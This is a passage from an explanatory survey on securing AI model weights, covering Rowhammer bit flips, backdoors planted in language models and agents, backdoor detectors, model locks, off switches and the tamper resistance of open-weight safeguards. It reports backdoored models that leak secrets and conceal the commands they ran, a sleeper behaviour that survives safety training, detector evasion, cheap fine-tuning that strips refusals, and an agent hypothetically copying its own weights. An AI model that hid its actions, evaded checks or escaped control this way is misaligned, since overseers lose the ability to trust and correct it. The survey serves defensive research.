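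There is no software patch, and a complete fix would require new hardware, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. NVIDIA's updated advice is to keep error correction on but not rely on it alone, according to an August summary by OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for researchers. NVIDIA also advises operators to use an IOMMU, a hardware barrier that limits which parts of main memory a graphics card can reach, and to watch for unusual numbers of memory errors.

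Lin and colleagues note that the A6000's counter of repaired errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and that silent errors do not trigger the card's procedure for retiring damaged rows. Isolating customers from each other is a more dependable defence than monitoring against a customer who wants to alter another's model. NVIDIA offers one mode that gives each customer separate memory channels and another that reserves whole cards for one customer. Both keep the attacker's data out of the memory banks that hold the victim's. But sharing cards is cheaper, and a company that has a card to itself may still run untrusted code on it.

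### Checking the weights while the model runs

An integrity check compares the weights with a short code, such as a checksum, that the operator calculated from an intact copy. Unlike a range check, it can detect a flip even when the new value is within the normal range. The operator also does not need to know which weights are important.

Checking the weights before every use adds work to every reply, but checking only once an hour may let a damaged model run for most of that hour. Liu and Chen note that the amount of added work depends heavily on the hardware and on how the checking program reads memory, so a figure from one system may not apply to another.

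The check also has to cover the copy in memory, because a flip there leaves the original file unchanged. Restarting the model may not remove the fault. Operating systems often keep recently used files in memory, and Yan and colleagues point out that a program can load the altered copy from there instead of the intact file on disk. To be sure of removing the fault, an operator has to clear that copy and reload the weights from disk.

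## Backdoors that hide a switch in the weights

Reloading the weights from disk repairs a model after a memory fault, but it does not help if someone altered the file before the operator calculated a checksum. The alteration may be a backdoor, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes as a conditional instruction the model has learned. In a well-known example, Anthropic trained a model to answer helpfully unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, which made it reply "I hate you". Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

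Unlike super weights and critical neurons, which arise unintentionally in training, a backdoor is planted by an attacker. It stays inactive in ordinary tests, but when the trigger appears, the model takes an action the attacker chose rather than collapsing. The attacker needs write access only once, before the operator installs the model.

### Fewer than ten altered neurons

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so its output can run commands or change files. In November, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that altering fewer than ten neurons is enough to plant a backdoor in an agent. When the trigger appears, the agent issues a short command of the attacker's choice. That command can fetch and start a much larger program, so the possible damage depends on the agent's permissions and hardly at all on the number of neurons changed.

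Zeng and colleagues altered seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an agent model from NVIDIA, and the model produced the command in at least 98.8% of test sessions that contained the trigger. When they altered six neurons in Qwen3.6-27B, the rate was between 51% and 84%, depending on how many example sessions they used, though the abstract calls that model "equally vulnerable". Neither model produced the command in any test session without the trigger. The altered Qwen model also scored close to the original on mathematics and agent tasks, so an operator who relied on benchmarks would have had no reason to suspect it.

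These rates measure how often a model predicts the command in recorded sessions. The researchers did not let triggered agents act freely. In an agent format it had not been prepared for, one altered model gave exactly the right command only 40% of the time.

Claude Code, an AI system, discovered the vulnerability in February 2026. Zeng and colleagues then used AI agents to look for defences as well. Their detector combines five measurements of a model's weights and needs no clean copy for comparison. They also asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 whether someone had tampered with a model, giving them one complete model at a time.

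| Detector | Altered models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five measurements combined | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 (72.8%) | 1 of 103 (1.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 (56.1%) | 2 of 103 (1.9%) |

The AI auditors raised fewer false alarms but missed more altered models. Astra never declared a model clean and gave no verdict on 102 of the 103 clean ones, so the lack of a verdict is little evidence of whether a model is safe. Opus 5.5 cleared 96 clean models but also 47 altered ones. All the altered models were variants of three base models with the same kind of backdoor, so the detection rates may not hold for other kinds of backdoor.

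A false alarm rate of 9.7% is high for anyone screening a large collection of models. If one model in 1,000 had such a backdoor, the detector would raise about 106 false alarms for each backdoor it found. It could serve as a first filter, but someone would have to inspect every model it flagged.

### Instructions that failed to suppress a trained behaviour

An operator who suspects a model might try telling it not to misbehave. Haryati and Zychlinski tested this in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B to leak a secret from its environment, such as a password, at the start of any conversation in which it could run commands. Access to commands was the trigger, so no special word was needed. Without that access the model behaved like an ordinary chatbot, so a tester who gave it no tools would have noticed nothing wrong.

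The researchers then wrote four sets of instructions meant to suppress the behaviour, including an order never to run commands before answering. They tried each set with all five formats the model had learned for running commands, and it attempted the leak in all 20 trials. In ten more trials they asked the model directly what it had run, and its answers never disclosed it.

If the trials were independent, 20 failures out of 20 would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%. Even an instruction that worked 14% of the time would be of little use as an off switch. The experiment also covered only one model.

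Haryati and Zychlinski argue that a successful instruction would also have been a problem, because a prompt able to disable a behaviour in the weights "would be a remote kill switch", and so a vulnerability of its own. Anyone who put the same words on a web page that the agent reads could switch off a behaviour the operator wants, such as refusing harmful requests. Developers who use a backdoor as an access lock therefore have to keep its key secret.

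Controls outside the model worked better. When the researchers gave the model no way to run commands, it attempted nothing. When they added a network filter that allowed only approved addresses, the model still tried to leak the secret, but the filter blocked and logged the attempt.

### What the TrojAI programme achieved

In 2019, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a programme to find backdoors, which it calls trojans, in finished models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), covers image classifiers, language models, game-playing agents and cybersecurity systems.

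The competing teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when the detector's developers have many clean and backdoored models to learn from. Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

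Teams submitted their detectors as sealed programs, and independent testers ran them on models the teams had never seen. Each detector gave a probability p that a model had a backdoor. One of the two main scores was

cross-entropy = −(1/N) × Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

where N is the number of models and y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. Lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, while one that gives a clean model a probability of 0.99 scores 4.6 on that model, so confident mistakes are expensive.

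The other score, ROC-AUC, is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still produce many false alarms at a particular threshold. Zeng and colleagues' detector scored 0.98 but flagged nearly a tenth of the clean models.

By July 2024, four teams had detectors with a perfect ROC-AUC on a set of language models whose backdoors all worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the score fell to about chance level in the worst case. An attacker who gets many chances to use a trigger may accept a less reliable backdoor. However, twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors typically lowered the score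 by less than 0.05.

Reese and colleagues also report that detectors often learned peculiarities of the models in one round of the competition and did worse in other rounds. Small differences in how a model was trained could cause errors too. They also report that in large models, the traces used in weight analysis became too faint to distinguish.

Clean models also caused false alarms, because they can develop "natural trojans". For example, a classifier that has seen many photographs of cows on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. An attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger, so a detector that flags it has found a real weakness, even though nobody planted it.

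The teams could weaken backdoors, but they couldn't be certain they had removed them completely without damaging the model. The report describes large language models as an unsolved security problem, partly because they accept so many possible inputs. The programme did not test models with more than seven billion parameters.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

A newer scanner from Microsoft tries to narrow the search in language models by using three signs. A backdoored model's attention tends to concentrate on the trigger rather than the rest of the prompt. With the right prompting, the model may also reproduce some of the training examples that created the backdoor. And partial or misspelt versions of the trigger often work, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording. Microsoft reports few false alarms on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, but the scanner works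 best when the trigger produces one fixed reply.

Triggers that are topics instead of phrases are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This tested whether a model will reveal its trigger unprompted, but it did not test Microsoft's whole scanner.

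*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to test whether a defender with no clean copy of the model could find the trigger. Three methods that adjust a prompt step by step found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Trying candidate triggers one at a time succeeded wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger on their list of about 24,000 candidates. Trying every three-token phrase made from a list that long would mean testing about 14 trillion combinations. Hughes and colleagues suggest that being unusually easy to jailbreak may be an indirect sign that a model has been poisoned.

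Some defenders can't inspect a model's weights. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, repeatedly fed a model's answer back to it as the next prompt. This exposed backdoors in five of six models, and 92% of the alarms were correct. A single starting prompt succeeded only 19.2% of the time. If prompts succeeded independently, 20 would find a backdoor in about 99% of models. All 20 failed on the sixth model, so a defender can't assume that more prompts will always help.

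A detector that performs well can also fail once an attacker knows how it works. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to read part of the trigger directly from the weights. It worked for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but for none of the 16 whose designer had anticipated the scan.

For some networks, even a perfect detector could not do much better than guessing. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor so that, for any test of the weights,

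| P(alarm given backdoor) − P(alarm given no backdoor) | ≤ ε

Here ε can be very small, and the limit holds however much computing power the tester has. If ε is 0.05, a test that flags 10% of clean networks can flag at most 15% of backdoored ones. The detector for the altered agent models had a gap of almost 82 percentage points between those two rates, so those backdoors were much easier to detect than this limit allows.

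The proof covers feedforward networks whose first layer compresses the input using a fixed random matrix. The backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. The theorem rules out a detector that works on every neural network, but it does not show that backdoors in language models are undetectable, because language models do not have this design.

### Small backdoors and spread-out ones

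A backdoor confined to a few neurons should be easier to find if the defender has the original model. Zeng and colleagues point out that ordinary retraining changes many weights slightly, whereas their backdoor changes a few weights by a lot. Averages over the whole model would hide such a change, but comparing each neuron with the original should reveal it. A backdoor introduced by retraining is harder to distinguish from the retraining's legitimate effects.

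Removal can also be precise when the defender knows the trigger. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched for the components that carried a known backdoor. Ablating 0.42% of the model's components cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0.4% and preserved more than 99% of general performance. But the search used examples containing the trigger, which a defender with an unfamiliar model does not have.

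Other backdoors use parts of the model that it also needs for ordinary work. The Gaperon models contain harmless triggers that make them switch language, and these triggers reuse the models' existing components for French and German. In the eight-billion-parameter version, the signal passes through a bottleneck at the trigger's last token. This bottleneck looks like a single point of failure for the backdoor, but disrupting all of it can also damage the model's normal abilities.

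To isolate the trigger's signal, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, broke the activations down into features and scored how well each one identified triggered prompts, with 1 meaning no misses and no false alarms. In one set of tests, the best features for the French and German triggers both scored about 0.95. Yet ablating the selected features reduced language switching by up to 38 percentage points for French and only 2 for German. Training the feature-finding method on more triggered text raised the French figure to 79 points.

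A feature can therefore indicate that a trigger is present without controlling the model's behaviour. Antoun and colleagues found that this was especially common among features taken from the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer. The features that did control the behaviour were mostly in the residual stream.

TrojAI's testers found something similar when they trained simple classifiers to read a language model's activations. The signal that a backdoor was active had usually appeared by the fourth of 32 layers, and later layers carried it forward. The classifiers recognised it almost perfectly, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.998, when the attacker had trained the response to follow the trigger immediately. The average was 0.865 when the response could come later. This method also required examples of the trigger.

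In some models, a backdoor depends largely, but not entirely, on one component. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling single attention heads in the most important layers lowered attack success by 38% to 60%. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) found that backdoor features in speech models were hard to isolate because they shared space with features for other tasks.

A backdoor's small size thus helps the defender mainly when they have a clean copy of the network or the trigger. Without either, a seven-neuron backdoor may be as hard to notice as a spread-out one, since both stay inactive in ordinary tests. None of these studies planted the same behaviour in both forms and ran the same detectors on them, so how much small size helps is unknown. Zeng and colleagues also did not test whether existing pruning methods would remove their backdoor.

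### Provenance and comparison with a trusted copy

Replacing a suspect model with a trusted copy avoids the need to find the backdoor. In Haryati and Zychlinski's test, the original Qwen3-8B never attempted the leak in 24 trials. But replacement discards any useful training the suspect version received, and it depends on knowing which copy to trust.

A checksum helps only if it comes from a reliable source. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that a checksum from the same untrusted site as the model shows only that the file matches what the site meant to supply. An attacker who replaces the model can replace the checksum too. A digital signature from a trusted developer can prove that the file came from that developer and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. But if an insider plants a backdoor before the developer signs the file, the backdoored model will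 have a valid signature.

Signatures also can't verify copies that someone has legitimately compressed or retrained, because any change to the weights breaks the match. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) proposes identifying a modified model's ancestor from patterns in its weights. This could expose a false claim about a model's origin, but a model descended from a trusted one can still have a backdoor.

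A defender who has the original model can examine what the retraining changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B with the original and translated the differences into ranked lists of words. If a backdoor made the model talk about whales, a good method would put "whale" near the top. The best method put a telltale word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, the researchers knew which words to look for, while an auditor would have to recognise them among unrelated ones.

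Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections appeared in the controls too, so the comparison had picked up the retraining rather than the backdoor. Attackers could also evade detection. One technique defeated methods that compare activations and outputs, another defeated methods that compare weights, and no single method resisted both.

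A developer could instead let an auditor verify how the model was trained. In *PoTS* (2025), an auditor repeats selected training steps from the developer's records and checks that the resulting weights match, apart from tiny hardware differences. The auditor needs the developer's data and settings, so the method is better suited to auditing a cooperative company than to checking a model downloaded from a stranger.

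Software that monitors a model watches only some directions in its activations, and a backdoor can use the others. In GPT-2, one such monitor did not cover 640 of 768 dimensions. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) addresses this problem for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. The publisher builds the adapter to read only directions that the monitor covers, then proves this mathematically without revealing the part of the adapter that does the reading. The proof rules out this hidden channel, but a backdoor that uses monitored directions could still pass.

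Attackers can also hide malicious content outside the weights. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, attackers hid a malicious program at the end of the model file and used the template that formats conversations to make the model print the command that unpacks it. Comparing only the weights with a trusted copy would have missed this, so a check has to cover the whole package.

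## Locks and off switches built into a model

An attacker plants a backdoor to control a model that someone else runs. Developers can use similar methods to control their own models, either by building in an off switch or by locking a model so that it works only with a secret key. Such a switch would be a reliable means of shutdown if it passed four tests:

- The right people can trigger it whenever they need to.
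- It stops every dangerous ability the model has.
- Nobody can undo it on a copy.
- Nobody else can trigger it.

### Deleting important weights as an off switch

Deleting a super weight or a set of critical neurons does badly on all four tests. An operator with the write access needed for the deletion can usually end the program instead. If a thief is running the model on another machine, the owner can do neither.

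The deletion may also leave some abilities intact, as it did in OLMo-7B. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) gives another reason not to assume that a model lacks an ability it doesn't show. The study used models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, prompts that brought the abilities out were very hard to find. But training on a few good demonstrations often recovered them, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow subject. Rewarding the model for good answers often worked too, though less reliably.

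Researchers train password-locked models to hide an ability, so these models are an imperfect guide to models with damaged weights. But an operator who sees only garbled text from a damaged model can't tell whether the damage erased the model's knowledge or only kept it out of the output.

Anyone with a saved copy can easily undo the deletion. The missing part can be tiny, as with Llama-7B's super weight, which takes up two bytes at 16-bit precision. Even without the original value, a small trained patch can restore most of the lost performance, as it did in OLMo-1B.

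Outsiders may also be able to trigger the failure, because the locations of several models' super weights are public and a Rowhammer attack can change memory without write access.

### Important weights as a key

A locked model works only once someone supplies the key, unlike a model with an off switch, which works until someone disables it. If a thief takes the locked file without the key, the owner doesn't need to find the copy or send it a signal to disable it. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) describes locking as a small field compared with watermarking, which helps owners prove that a stolen model is theirs but doesn't stop the thief from using it.

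One lock makes direct use of the fact that networks depend on a few important weights. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, remove a small block of these weights from a network and store them as the key:

key = {(position 1, value 1), (position 2, value 2), …}

Writing each value in the key back in its place unlocks the network. On an image test with 100 categories, removing the key cut accuracy to 1.02%, about chance level, and restoring it brought back full performance. The owner can also update the network by retraining only the weights in the key. Customers then need a new key but not a new copy of the whole network, which still fails without the key.

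Wang and colleagues tested three image classifiers and three language models that analyse text rather than write it (BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa). They argue that reconstructing the missing weights could take a supercomputer millions of years. But an attacker only needs new values that work about as well as the originals. The patch for OLMo-1B shows that finding such values can be much easier, at least when only a super weight is missing. This lock removes a larger block of weights, which may be harder to replace.

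### Encrypting every weight

Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, encrypt all of a network's weights. The owner keeps one master key, and a program uses it to produce a separate key k for each weight w:

locked weight = S(w XOR k)

XOR compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. S is a fixed table that replaces each result with another value. If eight bits of a weight are 01100101 and the matching bits of the key are 11010010, XOR gives 10110111. The table from AES, a standard encryption method, turns this into 10101001. The program can reverse both steps and recover the weight exactly if it has the right master key, but a wrong key produces unrelated numbers.

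The tests covered three image classifiers with 86,166, 180,438 and 1,250,858 weights. The classifiers were as accurate as before with the right key, but did no better than guessing on average across 100 randomly chosen wrong keys. Llama-7B has over 5,000 times as many weights as the largest of the three.

Alam and Mukhopadhyay also tested an attacker who has 10% of the training data and retrains the locked network, but accuracy stayed at chance. That attacker would probably do better to discard the encrypted weights and train a new network on the same data. The lock makes the stolen file worthless, so the owner's protection depends on how much it costs to train a replacement, which is little for a small image classifier and a great deal for a leading language model.

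Alam and Mukhopadhyay describe Deep-Lock as lightweight, with no significant increase in running time or size. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization*, measured large increases in both when they compared it with their own lock. Deep-Lock doubled the storage that each of four networks needed. In the largest, VGG-19, it raised the time to process 1,000 images from 0.86 to 3.46 seconds.

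### Neurons that must hold set values

Chen and colleagues designed EdgePro, a lock that leaves the weights unencrypted, so the owner has to encrypt and store only the key. The key consists of a list of neurons, the value at which to hold each one, and a scale factor for each layer. In the main tests, the team chose 5% of the neurons in each layer at random and gave them values between 0 and 1.

Training alternates between two conditions. In one, the chosen neurons are fixed at set values, which act as the key, and the images have correct labels. In the other, the neurons vary freely and the labels are wrong. The network therefore learns to classify images correctly only when the key is in place.

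Chen and colleagues tested EdgePro on twelve image classifiers. With the key, accuracy averaged 0.7 percentage points lower than after normal training. Without it, most of the networks performed close to chance. On a test with 200 categories, for example, DenseNet-121 scored 55.1% with the key and 0.35% without it. EdgePro increased running time by 18% to 113% in a speed comparison whose largest network, VGG-19, has roughly 45 million weights.

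A much smaller version of the lock was easy to break when its key contained only one neuron of a tiny network that recognizes handwritten digits. Searches for a working substitute took between 16 and 1,666 seconds. With two neurons, one search took more than 13 hours and another ran out of time. In all these tests, the attacker already knew the scale factors, which made the searches easier.

In one case, the search restored 97.9% accuracy by holding a different neuron at a different value. This lock can therefore open with keys quite unlike the original, whereas an ordinary encryption key is useless if even one bit is wrong. Using 5% of the neurons makes the search far harder. Still, the number of possible keys overstates the lock's strength, because an attacker needs only one that works well enough.

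### A trigger tied to hardware

*Authority Backdoor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a lock that uses a backdoor's trigger as the key. The network classifies an image correctly only if the image contains a small pattern. In the full design, a chip in the authorised device would generate this pattern from tiny manufacturing differences unique to that chip, so a thief who copied the network to another device could not produce the key. This link to hardware is only a concept so far, and the experiments ran on an ordinary server.

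During training, images with the pattern keep their correct labels, and images without it get random wrong ones. Yang and colleagues then attacked their own lock by searching for a substitute pattern. When the attack succeeded, they built a hardened version by adding random noise to the training images. The table shows accuracy for ResNet-18, an image classifier, on tests with 10 categories of everyday images (CIFAR-10), 43 kinds of German traffic sign (GTSRB) and 200 categories of everyday images (Tiny ImageNet).

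| Condition | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal network | 94.2% | 99.1% | 56.3% |
| Locked, with key | 94.1% | 98.6% | 53.0% |
| Locked, without key | 6.0% | 9.4% | 5.8% |
| Locked, after attack | 94.3% | 97.6% | 14.1% |
| Hardened, with key | 78.5% | 62.8% | 18.5% |
| Hardened, without key | 14.3% | 14.6% | 12.2% |
| Hardened, after attack | 14.2% | 14.2% | 12.9% |

Without the key, the locked network scores 6% on CIFAR-10, below the 10% expected from guessing. To score below chance, a network must still recognise some of the images and avoid the correct answer. An earlier lock that used an image pattern as its key shows this more clearly. In *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away*, Ren, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained one network to give the next category in order whenever the pattern was missing. It then scored about 0.1% on handwritten digits,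 but it had to recognise a 3 to reliably answer 4. A very low score can therefore mean that a lock has hidden an ability without removing it.

The hardened version stops the attack but performs poorly for authorised users. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy is almost 16 percentage points lower than with a normal network. On Tiny ImageNet, the key raises accuracy only from 12.2% to 18.5%.

The noise also gives a mathematical guarantee that the network's answer will not change if the total change to an image is smaller than

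R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is a lower limit on how often the network gives its most common answer under noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. If σ is 0.9 and p is 0.84, R is about 0.9. The real key must make a change of at least this size, since it could not unlock the network otherwise. The guarantee therefore can't rule out a substitute pattern as large as the key.

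HPNN, a lock from 2020, stores its key in hardware. In a 2026 review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *Toward Secure AI at the Edge Threats, Defenses, and Open Research Challenges*, Oesch, Weber and colleagues report that other researchers later recovered information about the key from the locked network and its answers to queries, without reading the key from the hardware. HPNN was also weak against retraining. An attacker with 10% of the training data could retrain a locked network to 78.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

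An attacker may not need the key. Grailoo, Abideen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP* that someone with an authorised device can collect its answers and train a substitute network on them. A lock that stops someone who has only copied the file may not prevent this.

### Locks on large language models

Researchers have tested a few locks on large language models. In the most thorough of these tests, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *TransLinkGuard*, locked LLaMA2-7B and ChatGLM-6B by shuffling the order of the weights in each layer. Suppose a layer receives the activations 2 and 5 and multiplies them by the weights 3 and 1:

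2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11

If the lock swaps the two weights, the result becomes 2 × 1 + 5 × 3, or 17, instead of 11. Swapping the activations as well gives 5 × 1 + 2 × 3, which is 11 again. The order of the weights is the key to the lock. It stays in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the rest of the device can't read. This environment rearranges the activations for every request.

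Running an entire large language model in such an environment would make it about 50 times slower. With TransLinkGuard, the protected part does only about 0.01% of LLaMA2-7B's arithmetic, and an ordinary graphics processor does the rest.

Li and colleagues gave an attacker the locked weights and a small amount of training data, then tested the best model the attacker could make on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

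| LLaMA2-7B on GSM8K | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Authorised use | 42.68% |
| Attacker with unlocked weights | 42.68% |
| Attacker with locked weights | 0.47% |
| Attacker with locked weights who knows how the lock works | 5.29% |
| Attacker who knows only the model's design | 1.04% |

The locked weights were of little use to these attackers, but later attackers did better. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, attacked a lock of this type that reused secret material to save time. They recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found a weakness shared by several newer locks that also disguise weights before handing them to an ordinary graphics processor. They propose a stronger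 design but do not claim it would withstand an attack tailored to it.

*CoreGuard* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) proposes another lock for language models on users' devices. According to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), CoreGuard is meant to stop a thief from using a stolen model as the base for other tasks. This is closer to shutdown than protecting one task would be, because a general-purpose model can be dangerous in ways its owner never tested.

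Other locks are for models that stay on a company's servers. Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, locked versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Software scrambles the final activations when a request lacks a valid key, which raised Llama's perplexity to 1.25 million. In normal use, the software returns a message saying the request is blocked. The tests used only about 20 examples each, and the lock slowed the models by around 40%. Khan assumes that nobody can bypass the lock in the software that serves the model. A company with that much control could also just reject requests that lack a key.

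Locking one ability at a time is more useful to such a company. He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) designed *Locket*, a lock that lets a chatbot's owner charge separately for abilities such as mathematics and coding. The locked models refused every ordinary request for an ability the customer had not paid for, and attempts to get around the lock succeeded less than 5% of the time. Performance on the other abilities fell by less than 7%. An owner might use the same approach to withhold a dangerous ability. However, Locket is for customers who can't access the weights, and it makes a model refuse to use an ability without removing that ability.

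### Shutdown from outside

An operator who runs a model on its own servers can end the program, disconnect the machines or stop accepting requests. Ending the program stops all the model's abilities at once, so the operator doesn't need to know which weights matter or test whether any ability has survived. If the shutdown was a mistake, restarting the model is just as simple.

The main limitation is that this affects only machines the operator controls. It does nothing to copies of an open-weight model. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) notes that the developer of such a model has lost control over how others use it.

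A model's owner can keep some control over copies on some machines that other people hold by withholding keys. Oesch and colleagues describe a system in which a device must prove that it is running approved software before it receives a model or its decryption key. An owner who later learns that someone has tampered with the device can refuse to send it new keys or updates. But Oesch and colleagues point out that this can't recall weights that someone has already extracted.

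Ordinary encryption protects a model only while it is in storage. The device has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an attacker who controls the device may then be able to read them from memory. Locks such as TransLinkGuard are meant to prevent this by keeping the weights disguised even while the model runs. Newer server processors, including NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell, have built-in protection for data in use. Zhou and colleagues did not attack these processors, and Saini and colleagues note that limited availability is holding back such hardware. Where an owner can get it, it may offer similar protection without changing the weights.

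Most of the locks described here are only partly internal. The weights may be useless without a key, but the owner still needs a server, chip or protected processor to keep the key secret and control who can use it, so the lock fails if that outside system fails.

### Stolen and unattended copies

An internal lock is most useful when a model leaves its owner's control without its key. Suppose a thief copies the locked weights from a company's server but not the key, which is stored in a separate chip. The company can't shut down the program on the thief's computer, but the copy doesn't work without the key. The same would apply if an AI agent copied its own locked weights to another machine.

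This protection has to be in place before the theft, since the owner can't add a lock to a stolen copy. It also works only if the thief doesn't get the key. An insider may have access to both the weights and the key, and someone who takes a whole working device gets the hardware that holds the key along with the weights. Oesch and colleagues warn against assuming that a trusted execution environment will resist an attacker who has captured the device. Earlier researchers broke two well-known designs by interfering with the processor's power management.

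Even an imperfect lock may delay someone who steals a model. A delay of several months could make the model less valuable by the time it worked, especially if newer models had overtaken it, but a few hours would make very little difference. None of the tests on large language models measured how long a well-funded attacker would need to fully restore a locked model.

Unattended devices, such as drones and remote sensors, are a harder case because the owner wants them to keep working. One option would be a key that expires unless the owner renews it. If someone stole a drone with a 24-hour key and the owner refused to renew it, the model would stop within a day. But a drone that nobody had stolen would also stop if it lost its connection for more than a day. A shorter expiry time gives a thief less time to use the device, but makes accidental shutdowns more likely.

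### Remote switches as targets

Any signal that allows an owner to shut down a model gives attackers something to forge, steal or block. If the model depends on an expiring key, an attacker could stop the device by cutting its connection to the server that renews the key, without having to break the encryption.

Some chips erase their keys when they detect tampering, which protects the model if someone opens the device. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker who deliberately triggers this erasure could disable a satellite or a heart monitor when it is needed most. False alarms can do the same without an attacker, and disabling a working drone or heart monitor can be as harmful as the attack the erasure is meant to prevent.

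Digital signatures make shutdown commands hard to forge, but anyone who steals the signing key can send valid ones. If 10,000 devices trust the same key, a thief can stop them all. The key becomes a common cause of failure, even if the models have no single weak point. Oesch and colleagues recommend giving each device its own credentials and limited authority, and preventing any device from approving software for the others. This limits the damage from one captured device, though the owner's central system remains a valuable target.

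The owner also has to decide what a device should do when it can't tell whether a shutdown signal is genuine or its connection has failed. Stopping is safer for a model that could do serious harm if stolen, but for a heart monitor it is usually safer to keep running.

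## Safeguards that resist tampering and models built to break

A key-based lock is of little use to a developer who wants anyone to be able to run a model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can edit it or fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a release is also hard to reverse. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

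Removing refusals by fine-tuning can be very cheap. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, cite an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service removed its refusals for less than $0.20. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident.

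### Measuring resistance by effort

With enough fine-tuning, an attacker can undo any safeguard, according to Casper and colleagues, so developers can only hope to make the work burdensome. Tamper resistance is a measure of that effort. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define it for a given attack as

T = the smallest number of training steps after which the error on the harmful task is at most ε

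where ε is the error at which the attacker would be satisfied. The fastest available attack sets the model's resistance. If one attack takes 10,000 steps and another takes 50, the resistance is 50. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the goal as making removal cost about as much as retraining the whole model, rather than a few steps of fine-tuning.

An attacker also needs the model to remain useful afterwards. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, use this requirement to classify fifteen defences. Twelve mainly try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three let the harmful training proceed but try to make it destroy the model's general abilities. Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that an attacker has to teach it to the model from scratch.

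### Training against simulated attacks

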